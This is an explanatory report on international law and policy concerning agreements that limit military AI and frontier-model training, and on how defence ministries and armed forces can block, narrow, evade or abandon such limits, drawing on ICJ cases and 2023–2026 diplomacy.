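# Whether international AI arms control agreements survive repudiation by defence establishments

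## What has been agreed on military AI, and what repudiation means

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, keep or use. Heads of government and diplomats usually conclude them, and each state's defence establishment (its defence ministry, general staff, armed services and weapons agencies) has to carry them out. Since 2023 governments have begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) in armed forces, and some proposals would also limit the training of the most capable AI models. Repudiation is any act by which a defence establishment refuses, narrows, evades or ends a limit its state has agreed to. Some of these acts have legal effect, such as a withdrawal that a president announces at the generals' urging. Many do not, but they can still leave an agreement very weak in practice.

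Compliance with a limit on military AI is hard to judge when a leader agrees to it without the ministry that must obey it in the room. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. The next day the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television channel that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) An officer who commands an AI targeting system, or an official who buys one, therefore has to work out from Bessent's interview what counts as a major operation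 and how much human involvement is enough. If either concludes that the system already complies, nobody can cite a written agreement to dispute it.

### From an oral understanding to a treaty

International agreements come in four main legal forms, and the more formal ones are usually harder to disown. An oral understanding is the least formal. International law does not rule out that spoken words bind a state if the speaker had the authority to commit it and meant to do so, but this is hard to show when each side publishes its own account. After Shenzhen, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control", but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military operations.

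A political commitment is a written agreement that the endorsing governments do not intend to be legally binding. It uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". Two broad texts on military AI take this form. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that it adds nothing to the endorsing states' obligations under international law. The second came out of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Spain, where 35 of the 85 states attending signed, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. A state that ignores a political commitment may lose some trust, but it owes the others no legal remedy and can stop complying at any time. In 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share information about its armed forces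 under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for military transparency. War on the Rocks (2026) cites this as an example of how easily states can abandon voluntary measures.

In American law, an executive agreement is an international agreement that the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote the constitution requires for treaties. It binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does, so the distinction makes no difference to the other government. It matters inside the United States because a later president can usually end the agreement as quickly as an earlier one made it, and because generals who dislike it may get no ratification hearing at which to object.

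A treaty, the highest form of agreement, goes through several stages, and a defence establishment can intervene at any of them. Negotiators settle a text, and governments sign it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signing obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose, although its limits do not yet apply. Each state then ratifies the treaty, consenting to be bound by it, usually after its legislature approves. Military chiefs may testify for or against ratification. The treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, often after a fixed number of states have ratified it. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, often on the ground of its supreme interests. Some treaties also expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, did in February 2026.

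How long this takes depends on the treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980, and its protocols, which are small separate treaties, cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). If its parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028, the convention's rules would bring it into force six months after twenty states had consented to it, and it would bind only the states that consented. A party could leave by giving a year's notice, but if it was fighting a war when the year ran out, it would remain bound until the war ended.

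### The agreements that exist in December 2026

No agreement on military AI in the table below is more than a political commitment. The last entry is a mandate for further work in the only talks that could still lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons within the CCW.

| Date | Agreement | Form | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Political commitment | Ten guidelines for armed forces | Steene and Jenks |
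| November 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding | Leaders' statement, not binding | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | War on the Rocks |
| February 2026 | REAIM "Pathways to Action" | Political commitment | 35 of 85 states signed at the summit; the United States and China did not | Asia Financial |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | Talks on AI risks and a line for reporting incidents; no verification | War on the Rocks |
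| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding | Oral | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | VOA |
| 21 November 2026 | CCW review conference | Mandate for experts | An instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, legal form open | Anews |

The 2023 Declaration addresses the gap between those who make commitments and the armed forces that must carry them out. Its first measure is that states "should ensure their military organizations adopt and implement these principles". The US Department of Defense also helped to write the text. Shawn Steene, who took part in developing it, was a policy adviser in the department, and he and Jenks credit officials and officers there as well as the State Department. Several measures follow what the department was already doing. The call for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems matches the reviews required by the department's directive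 on autonomous weapons, and the measure on unintended bias comes from its AI principles. Endorsement therefore required little change from the American armed forces. The number of endorsing states rose from 32 at the start of November 2023 to 54 by March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that they held their first plenary meeting that month and planned three working groups.

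Outsiders can do little to check compliance with the Declaration. Under one measure, the methods, data and documentation behind a military AI system should be open to audit by "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks explain that this is not meant to require audits by anyone outside the defence establishment. Endorsing states also undertake to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the Declaration, but they decide what is appropriate. If a ministry quietly dropped one of the ten measures, outsiders would have to rely mainly on the ministry itself to find out.

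REAIM began as an initiative of two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, and support for it has shrunk. More than 50 states endorsed the document of its first summit in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed that of the second in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). At the third summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 states endorsed the document. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The United States endorsed the first two documents but not the third, and China endorsed only the first. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies,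 even if these were not legally binding.

The commitments were not very concrete. REAIM (2026), the outcome document, invites states and others to test systems rigorously, keep audit trails, train operators, and ensure that AI which advises commanders supports human judgement rather than replaces it. But human involvement should be "appropriate" to the operational context, and states share information on their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security". In practice, the defence ministry is likely to judge both. RSIS notes that the document also omits a proposal from REAIM's own expert commission for a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Dutch Defence Minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would be safer if all held back, but each fears being the only one that does.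 A defence minister has a professional reason to feel that fear more keenly than a diplomat might, but Brekelmans's government still signed the document.

The September 2026 arrangement between the United States and China is narrower. According to the American account of the White House summit, the two sides set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. War on the Rocks finds the Chinese account looser, with references to continuing a dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse. Because the arrangement limits nothing that either side may build or use, War on the Rocks classes it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*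 (2026) reports that, before Shenzhen, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

An incident channel can still fail if a ministry is reluctant to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protects sensitive information, and suggested that existing AI safety institutions or new regulators might run it. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for each side choosing a different kind of institution. When they agreed in 1987 to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk, the American one went to the State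 Department and the Soviet one to the Ministry of Defence. If a military system causes the incident, an office outside the defence establishment can report only what the armed forces choose to tell it.

The CCW review conference in Geneva, which ended before dawn on 21 November 2026, came closest to a treaty but still fell well short of one. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. About 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call for such negotiations. But the convention works by consensus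 among its 128 parties, so a single objection can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the final days. The proposal at the start of the week was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol had become an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts are to work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form.

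This is a small advance, because the experts may now write the instrument itself. Their previous mandate was "considering and formulating" a set of elements of an instrument, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, but any state that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028 under the same rule.

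Accounts differ on the role of the United States. Løvold says that Washington and Moscow weakened the text together. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a Guardian report in which diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said that the American delegates had looked for a way to consensus. According to the same report, the United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it hesitated to accept a binding treaty on the subject. An administration can evidently accept an oral understanding without being willing to accept a protocol.

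As of December 2026, no binding international limit specific to military AI is in force, and there does not appear to be one on training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Armed forces that use AI are still subject to the general law of armed conflict. They must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whether a person or an AI system picks the target.

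Proposals for training limits count training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. It measures a quantity of work, like the litres of fuel that a journey takes, and one should not confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. A common rule of thumb puts the compute at

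6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about 17 days. The total is the same whether the model will go on to draft letters or choose targets, which is one reason why a training limit would concern defence ministries even if nobody had them in mind.

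### What can become of a limit

If a treaty prohibited any weapon from attacking people unless a human had approved the target, and a general staff disliked the treaty, six outcomes would be possible.

- *Blocked.* The president signs, the chiefs of staff tell the legislature that the treaty is dangerous, and the state never ratifies. The limit never takes legal effect for that state.
- *Narrowed.* The treaty is in force, and the ministry openly maintains that an officer who switches a weapon on in the morning has approved everything it will hit that day.
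- *Evaded.* The treaty leaves out missile defence. The ministry moves the weapon into a missile defence unit and goes on using it much as before.
- *Secretly violated.* The forces attack without approval and hide the fact from the other parties, and possibly from their own government.
- *Lawfully ended.* The state gives notice under the withdrawal clause, waits out the period and leaves, or lets the treaty expire.
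- *Kept.* The forces give up something that they wanted and could have had, and inspections, budgets or archives bear this out.

The same treaty may pass through several of these in turn. A ministry that narrows or evades a treaty can still claim to comply, and may believe it does. Calling an agreement "kept" takes more than showing that it survived, because an agreement that requires the armed forces to do only what they already do will survive without restraining anybody. Where the 2023 Declaration follows the Pentagon's existing directives, American compliance would be weak evidence that military AI agreements hold.

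It also matters whether a president changes the policy or the army defies it. Defiance would mean that an army builds what its president has promised not to build and hides this from the president. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" the Biden administration's memorandum. In that case, a president changed his predecessor's policy and the Pentagon received new orders. The United States supported REAIM in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, which also seems to be a change of presidential policy.

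Many cases mix the two. A defence minister may persuade the cabinet to adopt the ministry's existing position as government policy. A president may suspect that the forces are reading an agreement narrowly and prefer not to ask. In Geneva the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This could have been a ministry's resistance, a decision by President Vladimir Putin, or a bargaining tactic, and the reports do not show which. The most useful facts for sorting such cases are whether the head of government knew and whether they approved. The forbidden weapon is just as dangerous to a rival state either way, but the rival's diplomats need to know whether they have to persuade the leader or whether the leader's own forces are disregarding government policy.

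## Whether a ministry or an army can disown what a state has agreed

Suppose a president signs a treaty under which no party may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later her defence minister tells parliament that the limit does not cover classified computers. The treaty does not mention classified computers, and the other parties protest. Lawyers would ask who had the power to bind the state, whether its constitution excuses it from complying, whether it could withdraw, and whether it is responsible for what its army does. If the treaty is in force, the minister loses on nearly every point. Under a weaker kind of agreement, the state may be able to disregard the limit even if she loses these arguments.

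Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, the convention's main rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. In *Maritime Delimitation* (2017), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, applied them to Somalia and Kenya, neither of which was a party to the convention.

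The first question is what the limit covers. Under Article 31 of the convention, the words of a treaty have their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. One party cannot change that meaning by announcing its own reading. If the treaty limits "any model", it covers models on classified computers. If it limits models trained in "commercial data centres", the minister may be right. Her speech to parliament, a year after ratification, is not a reservation. Her government could have attached the exclusion as a formal reservation when it ratified, if the treaty allowed reservations, and the other parties would then have had a chance to object.

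### Who speaks for the state

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state by virtue of their office. Anyone else who signs a treaty, including a defence minister, normally needs "full powers", a document authorising them to do so, unless the circumstances show that the states concerned treated them as authorised. If a chief of staff signed a limit on AI training with a foreign counterpart without authority, the signature would have no legal effect unless the state later confirmed it.

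In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice accepted that ministers other than the foreign minister can sometimes bind a state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Rwanda, relying partly on the Genocide Convention. Rwanda had joined that convention with a reservation against the clause that gives the Court jurisdiction. Congo argued that Rwanda had since given up the reservation, citing a 2005 speech in which the Rwandan justice minister told a UN commission that past reservations "will shortly be withdrawn". Rwanda answered that a justice minister could not bind it. The Court did not accept this, because states increasingly authorise ministers with technical portfolios to bind them on matters within their field, and human rights fell within hers. But she had named no particular reservation and given no date, so the Court found that her words were at most a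 very general declaration of intent.

By the same reasoning, a defence minister can probably bind her state on some military matters, which might include how the armed forces use their computers. That does not mean she can release the state from a promise, because the other parties to a treaty have rights under it that she cannot remove by speaking to her own parliament.

Congo also relied on a 1995 decree by Rwanda's president withdrawing all the country's reservations to international agreements. Rwanda said that the decree had lapsed because parliament never approved it. The International Court of Justice held that, whether or not the decree was valid at home, it had no effect abroad because Rwanda had never notified the other parties. A ministry's internal directive excluding classified computers would fail for the same reason if the government later presented it as a withdrawal. The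 convention requires written notice of withdrawal, and if a defence minister signs the notice alone, the other parties may ask to see her full powers.

### Whether domestic law is an excuse

The minister might then argue that the constitution puts secret military facilities beyond the reach of treaties, or that the president needed the approval of a defence council and never obtained it. The first argument fails under Article 27, which bars a state from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The second is about whether the state ever validly consented, which Article 46 allows a state to contest only in narrow circumstances. The state must show that its consent broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance about the power to make treaties, and that the violation was manifest, meaning "objectively evident" to any state acting normally and in good faith.

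Governments have made this kind of claim before the Court in three cases similar to the minister's, and the claim failed each time.

The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), in Qatar v. Bahrain, held by 15 votes to 1 that a document headed "Minutes" was binding. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed it in Doha in December 1990. It recorded that the Saudi king would go on mediating in a territorial dispute until May 1991, after which the dispute could go to the Court. When Qatar sued, Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was making a legally binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory took effect only once it had become law. The Court found it unnecessary to ask what he had intended,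 because he had signed a text recording commitments and could not afterwards call it a political understanding. Bahrain also argued that Qatar had not followed its own constitutional procedure for treaties, which suggested that Qatar had not seen the minutes as a treaty either. The Court replied that even if Qatar had not, the actual terms of the minutes would prevail.

Cameroon v. Nigeria is the closest case to a veto by the armed forces. In 1975 the two heads of state signed the Maroua Declaration, which drew part of their maritime boundary. Nigeria, which was under military rule at the time, later argued that the declaration was invalid because its Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice (2002) held that the declaration had entered into force on signature. The court accepted that constitutional rules on who may sign treaties are of fundamental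 importance, but it held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it. Other states may generally assume that a head of state can sign. Nigeria also relied on a letter that its head of state had sent to his Cameroonian counterpart in August 1974, but the court did not regard it as a specific warning that his commitments would not bind the Nigerian government.

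In Somalia v. Kenya, Somalia's signatory held a more junior office. In April 2009 Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's minister for national planning signed a memorandum of understanding. Each country agreed not to object when the other asked a UN commission to consider its claim to the outer continental shelf. Somalia's parliament rejected the memorandum that August. In 2014 the Somali foreign minister wrote to the UN that the memorandum was not in force, that the planning minister had not shown he had authority to sign, and that the Kenyans had known it would need ratification. At the hearing in 2016 Kenya's counsel called the parliamentary vote irrelevant and cited Article 27, according to Somalia Newsroom's *Video Transcript and Highlights of Kenya and Somalia's Maritime Border Battle* (2016).

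The International Court of Justice sided with Kenya on this point. The day before the memorandum was signed, Somalia's prime minister had signed full powers for the planning minister that did not mention ratification. The memorandum itself provided that it would enter into force on signature, and there was no evidence that anyone had warned the Kenyans. Somalia had also waited too long to object. Its prime minister wrote to the UN eighteen days after the vote in parliament without questioning the memorandum's validity, and Somalia's first doubts reached the UN only in March 2010. Under the rule reflected in Article 45, a state that knows of a defect in its consent but continues to treat the agreement as valid can lose the right to contest it.

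All three claims failed because they relied on things the other side could not see, such as a minister's private understanding or a constitutional requirement unknown to the neighbours. Nigeria had argued that neighbouring states should follow each other's constitutional developments. This argument has some merit, since the Court's approach lets a president commit a country without the approval of the bodies that were supposed to give it. The judges answered that states have no general duty to keep informed about each other's constitutions. Otherwise every signature would be open to challenge on grounds that only the signatory's own lawyers could assess.

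A defence council that wants its veto to have effect abroad should therefore have it written into a published law and make sure the other governments know about it before the president signs. The simplest course is to insist that the treaty itself require ratification.

### Before ratification, and without an exit

If the training limit requires ratification and the state has only signed, its duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's purpose lasts until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The defence minister's declaration is unlikely to make that clear by itself, since it concerns what the treaty covers, not whether the state will join. The United States made its intention clear in 2002, when it wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed in 2000.

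Whether one large training run would defeat the treaty's purpose depends on what that purpose is. If the parties want to slow the growth of training from some later date, a run during the waiting period probably does little harm. If they want no model above the ceiling to exist, the run is much more serious. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a missile that it built before a treaty took effect, but a trained model is a file, and the ministry would find it hard to prove that it had deleted every copy. The other parties would have a reasonable case under Article 18, though no court appears to have decided one like it.

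The government may instead decide to leave the treaty. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Even then, the government must give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretariat replied that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed.

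If a treaty limiting AI training had no withdrawal clause, the parties could dispute whether a state may leave it. The defence ministry could argue that governments have almost never accepted arms control without an exit, so a right to leave is part of the nature of such treaties. The other parties could reply that, given this history, the negotiators knew how to write a withdrawal clause and evidently left it out. The second argument seems stronger if the records show that the negotiators rejected a proposed clause. Under either argument, the limit would apply to the classified computers for at least another year.

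### When the army acts on its own

Suppose an army research command trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a classified cluster, and the president truthfully says that she had forbidden it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state. The commission is a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly. The Assembly only took note of the articles, but lawyers generally treat nearly all of them as customary law.

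Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Armies and defence ministries are both state organs. Article 7 extends this to an organ acting in its official capacity "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The research command's run therefore counts as the state's conduct. The state cannot use the president's order as a defence against the other parties, though the order may matter a great deal at the commander's court martial.

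In Congo v. Uganda, the International Court of Justice (2005) applied this rule to soldiers. Ugandan troops had fought in eastern Congo from 1998, and Congo accused them of killing and torturing civilians and of looting. The Court held Uganda responsible for the conduct of its officers and soldiers, even if they had disobeyed instructions or exceeded their authority. Uganda had to answer for its soldiers' looting even though the Court did not find that its government had a policy of plundering Congo's natural resources.

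*Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a commentary on the later reparations judgment, explains that Uganda did not have to pay for damage by rebel groups it did not control, except where its support for a group had a sufficiently direct link to the injury. Control would also matter for AI, because defence ministries buy much of their computing and many of their models from companies. A company's training run counts as the state's if the ministry directs or controls it, but not if the company exceeds the ceiling on its own initiative. Even then, the state may be in breach if the treaty obliges it to keep companies on its territory below the ceiling.

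### When a spoken promise binds

In the classic example of a binding oral promise, a Danish envoy asked Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, in July 1919 whether his government would object to Danish sovereignty over all of Greenland. Ihlen replied some days later that Norway would make no difficulties. In 1931 Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, held that Ihlen's reply bound Norway because he had given it as foreign minister, on behalf of his government, to another government's representative, on a question within his field. Ihlen's own note of what he said also helped Denmark's case.

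The Nuclear Tests cases went further, because France had not made its promise in reply to another state. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the French president and several of his ministers said publicly that France would move to underground tests after that year's series. The International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France, so there was no longer a dispute to decide. A unilateral statement binds a state that makes it publicly and intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it. In the Rwandan case, the Court relied on the same judgments for the condition that the statement's terms be clear and specific.

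France's defence minister repeated the promise on television and at a press conference, and the Court treated his statements and the president's as a whole. So a defence minister who announces that her forces will not train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, "on classified computers or any others", may bind the state even if the treaty never enters into force. If she instead declares that classified computers are exempt, she promises nothing and does not reduce the other parties' rights.

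A state can rely on a promise of this kind only for what its words cover. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would also need clear words and an intention to be bound.

### How the answer changes with the form of the agreement

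The table assumes that the wording of the limit covers classified computers.

| Form of the training limit | Effect of the minister's declaration | Is a run above 10²⁶ FLOP a breach of international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | Makes it harder to show what the leaders meant | Only if the other side can prove clear words and an intention to be bound |
| Political commitment | Announces a change of policy | No |
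| Treaty signed but not ratified | None on the text | Only if the run would defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Agreement in force on signature | None | Yes, unless the state's consent was manifestly invalid |
| Treaty in force, with a withdrawal clause | None; it is not a notice of withdrawal | Yes, until the state has given notice and the period has run out |
| Treaty in force, with no withdrawal clause | None | Yes, for at least twelve months after notice and perhaps indefinitely |

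The answer differs most between a political commitment and an agreement that enters into force on signature, and the two can look alike on paper. Bahrain's foreign minister thought he had signed a political commitment but found that he had signed a binding agreement. Defence ministries often conclude memoranda of understanding with each other, and a memorandum on testing AI models could bind both states if it records firm commitments and the signatories have authority. Officials who want it to remain a political commitment should say so in the text.

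### What the rules leave to the army

These rules settle which state is in breach and give the other parties some remedies, but they provide no way to shut down the computers involved. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, Article 60 entitles the other to suspend or end the treaty. The convention counts unlawful repudiation as a material breach, so a declaration about classified computers might qualify if it came from the government as a whole and meant that the state no longer accepted the limit. But ending the treaty releases both sides, so a general staff that wanted to be rid of the limit would achieve its aim.

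The other parties may not even get a court to rule on the dispute. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China have not given it general consent. The court found that it had no jurisdiction over Congo's case against Rwanda, because Rwanda's reservation still applied and the other grounds for jurisdiction also failed. The judges therefore never ruled on what Rwandan troops had done.

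Armies have also been slow to act on judgments against their states. In *Land and Maritime Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria* (2002), the International Court of Justice asked Nigeria to withdraw its military and police forces from the Bakassi peninsula quickly and unconditionally. Nigeria's government at first rejected the ruling. Its troops left in August 2006, two months after the presidents of Nigeria and Cameroon signed a separate withdrawal agreement that the UN Secretary-General helped to broker.

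## Leaders' understandings on military AI in the hands of defence departments

A political commitment gives other governments no legal remedy, so a defence department that dislikes one has little reason to denounce it. The department can leave the leaders' wording unchanged and decide for itself what it requires. It defines the terms, writes the directive that officers follow, grants waivers from that directive, and buys weapons that make sense only under its own interpretation. The president may keep citing the commitment in good faith while the forces do what they would have done without it.

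The United States and China have reached two understandings on military AI that a defence department could deprive of practical effect. The first, from November 2024, concerns nuclear weapons, and the second, from November 2026, concerns military decisions in general. There is no public sign that either country's defence establishment has rejected them.

### What the leaders agreed in Lima and Shenzhen

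When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. A separate official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. It was unclear whether talks would follow.

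The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and little else. AI may still sort the radar and satellite data used to warn a president of incoming missiles, estimate how much time remains, and rank the possible replies. A president with a few minutes left and one recommended option still makes the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the principle an important point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. This integration is compatible with the statement, which leaves such systems out.

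The Lima understanding also required little of the American forces. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, which went further than the leaders did in Lima. In December 2024 Congress added a similar principle to the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the armed forces. It declared that AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in executing the president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy without penalties. However, a defence secretary cannot change an act of Congress by memorandum, and the Shenzhen understanding has no comparable support in American law.

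Bessent, who announced that understanding on television, is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. There is no written text, so his statement is the most detailed account of the agreement. He described it in more than one way. In a single sentence he said that people should always be "involved" in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that it should not act autonomously "for major military actions".

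"Any military decisions" covers the choice of a supply route as well as a missile strike, but the rule requires only that humans be "involved". The rule on "major military actions" covers much less but is stricter, because AI must not be autonomous in them. The Straits Times reported that Bessent also said in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which applies only to major operations and requires only human involvement.

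The differences would matter in an ordinary offensive. Suppose a general orders an attack, and for three days drones find and strike vehicles with nobody watching. The forces comply with the version about launching, because a human launched the operation. They probably violate the rule on major actions, since the offensive is major and the drones act autonomously. They also violate the rule on any decisions, unless the general's order counts as involvement in every strike.

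Bessent joined the two rules with "and", so the natural reading is that both apply. Humans would take part in every military decision and keep some tighter control, which he did not describe, over major actions. A department's lawyer could argue that if humans had to take part in every decision, the leaders would not have needed a separate rule for major actions, so they must have cared about major actions. Lawyers often argue this way about treaties, on the principle that every clause should have some effect. The argument is weak when applied to a television interview, but nobody has a text that could refute it.

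China's account is even looser. The call to keep AI under human control, which Rediff quotes from Xinhua, could apply to a targeting system or to a bank's customer service. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work, how anyone would monitor it, or which actions are "major". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story, that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and that the White House did not answer a request for further comment.

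### What the two defence ministries have said

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, does not appear to have commented publicly on Bessent's account by early December 2026. China's defence ministry has spoken about Shenzhen but has not made clear whether it meant the understanding on AI. On 26 November a journalist asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary after the summit. He replied that the two militaries were in regular contact and that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus". The Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, published the transcript as *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

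Chen did not mention AI in that answer, and "important consensus" may be just a standard phrase. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) uses it to describe the purpose of military talks in Shanghai, which began the day before Trump and Xi met and dealt with safety at sea and in the air.

A defence department's silence is poor evidence of repudiation, since the department may be waiting for instructions, consider the announcement the president's business, or think it already complies. The last is quite plausible for the Pentagon. In June an official there said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. If "critical" means roughly what Bessent meant by "major", the department had announced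 its compliance five months before the leaders met.

In March, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned the United States against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026). In September the defence minister, Dong Jun, called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI grows, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). But warning a rival does not commit China's own forces to anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries can. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

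### From the leaders' words to weapons in the field

A leaders' understanding changes what soldiers do only if someone turns it into orders. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI. Washington has no equivalent, and the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for the subject, The Straits Times reported in September. If the White House sends the Pentagon no text to carry out, officials there will probably start from their existing rules.

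The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained in Geneva that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting.

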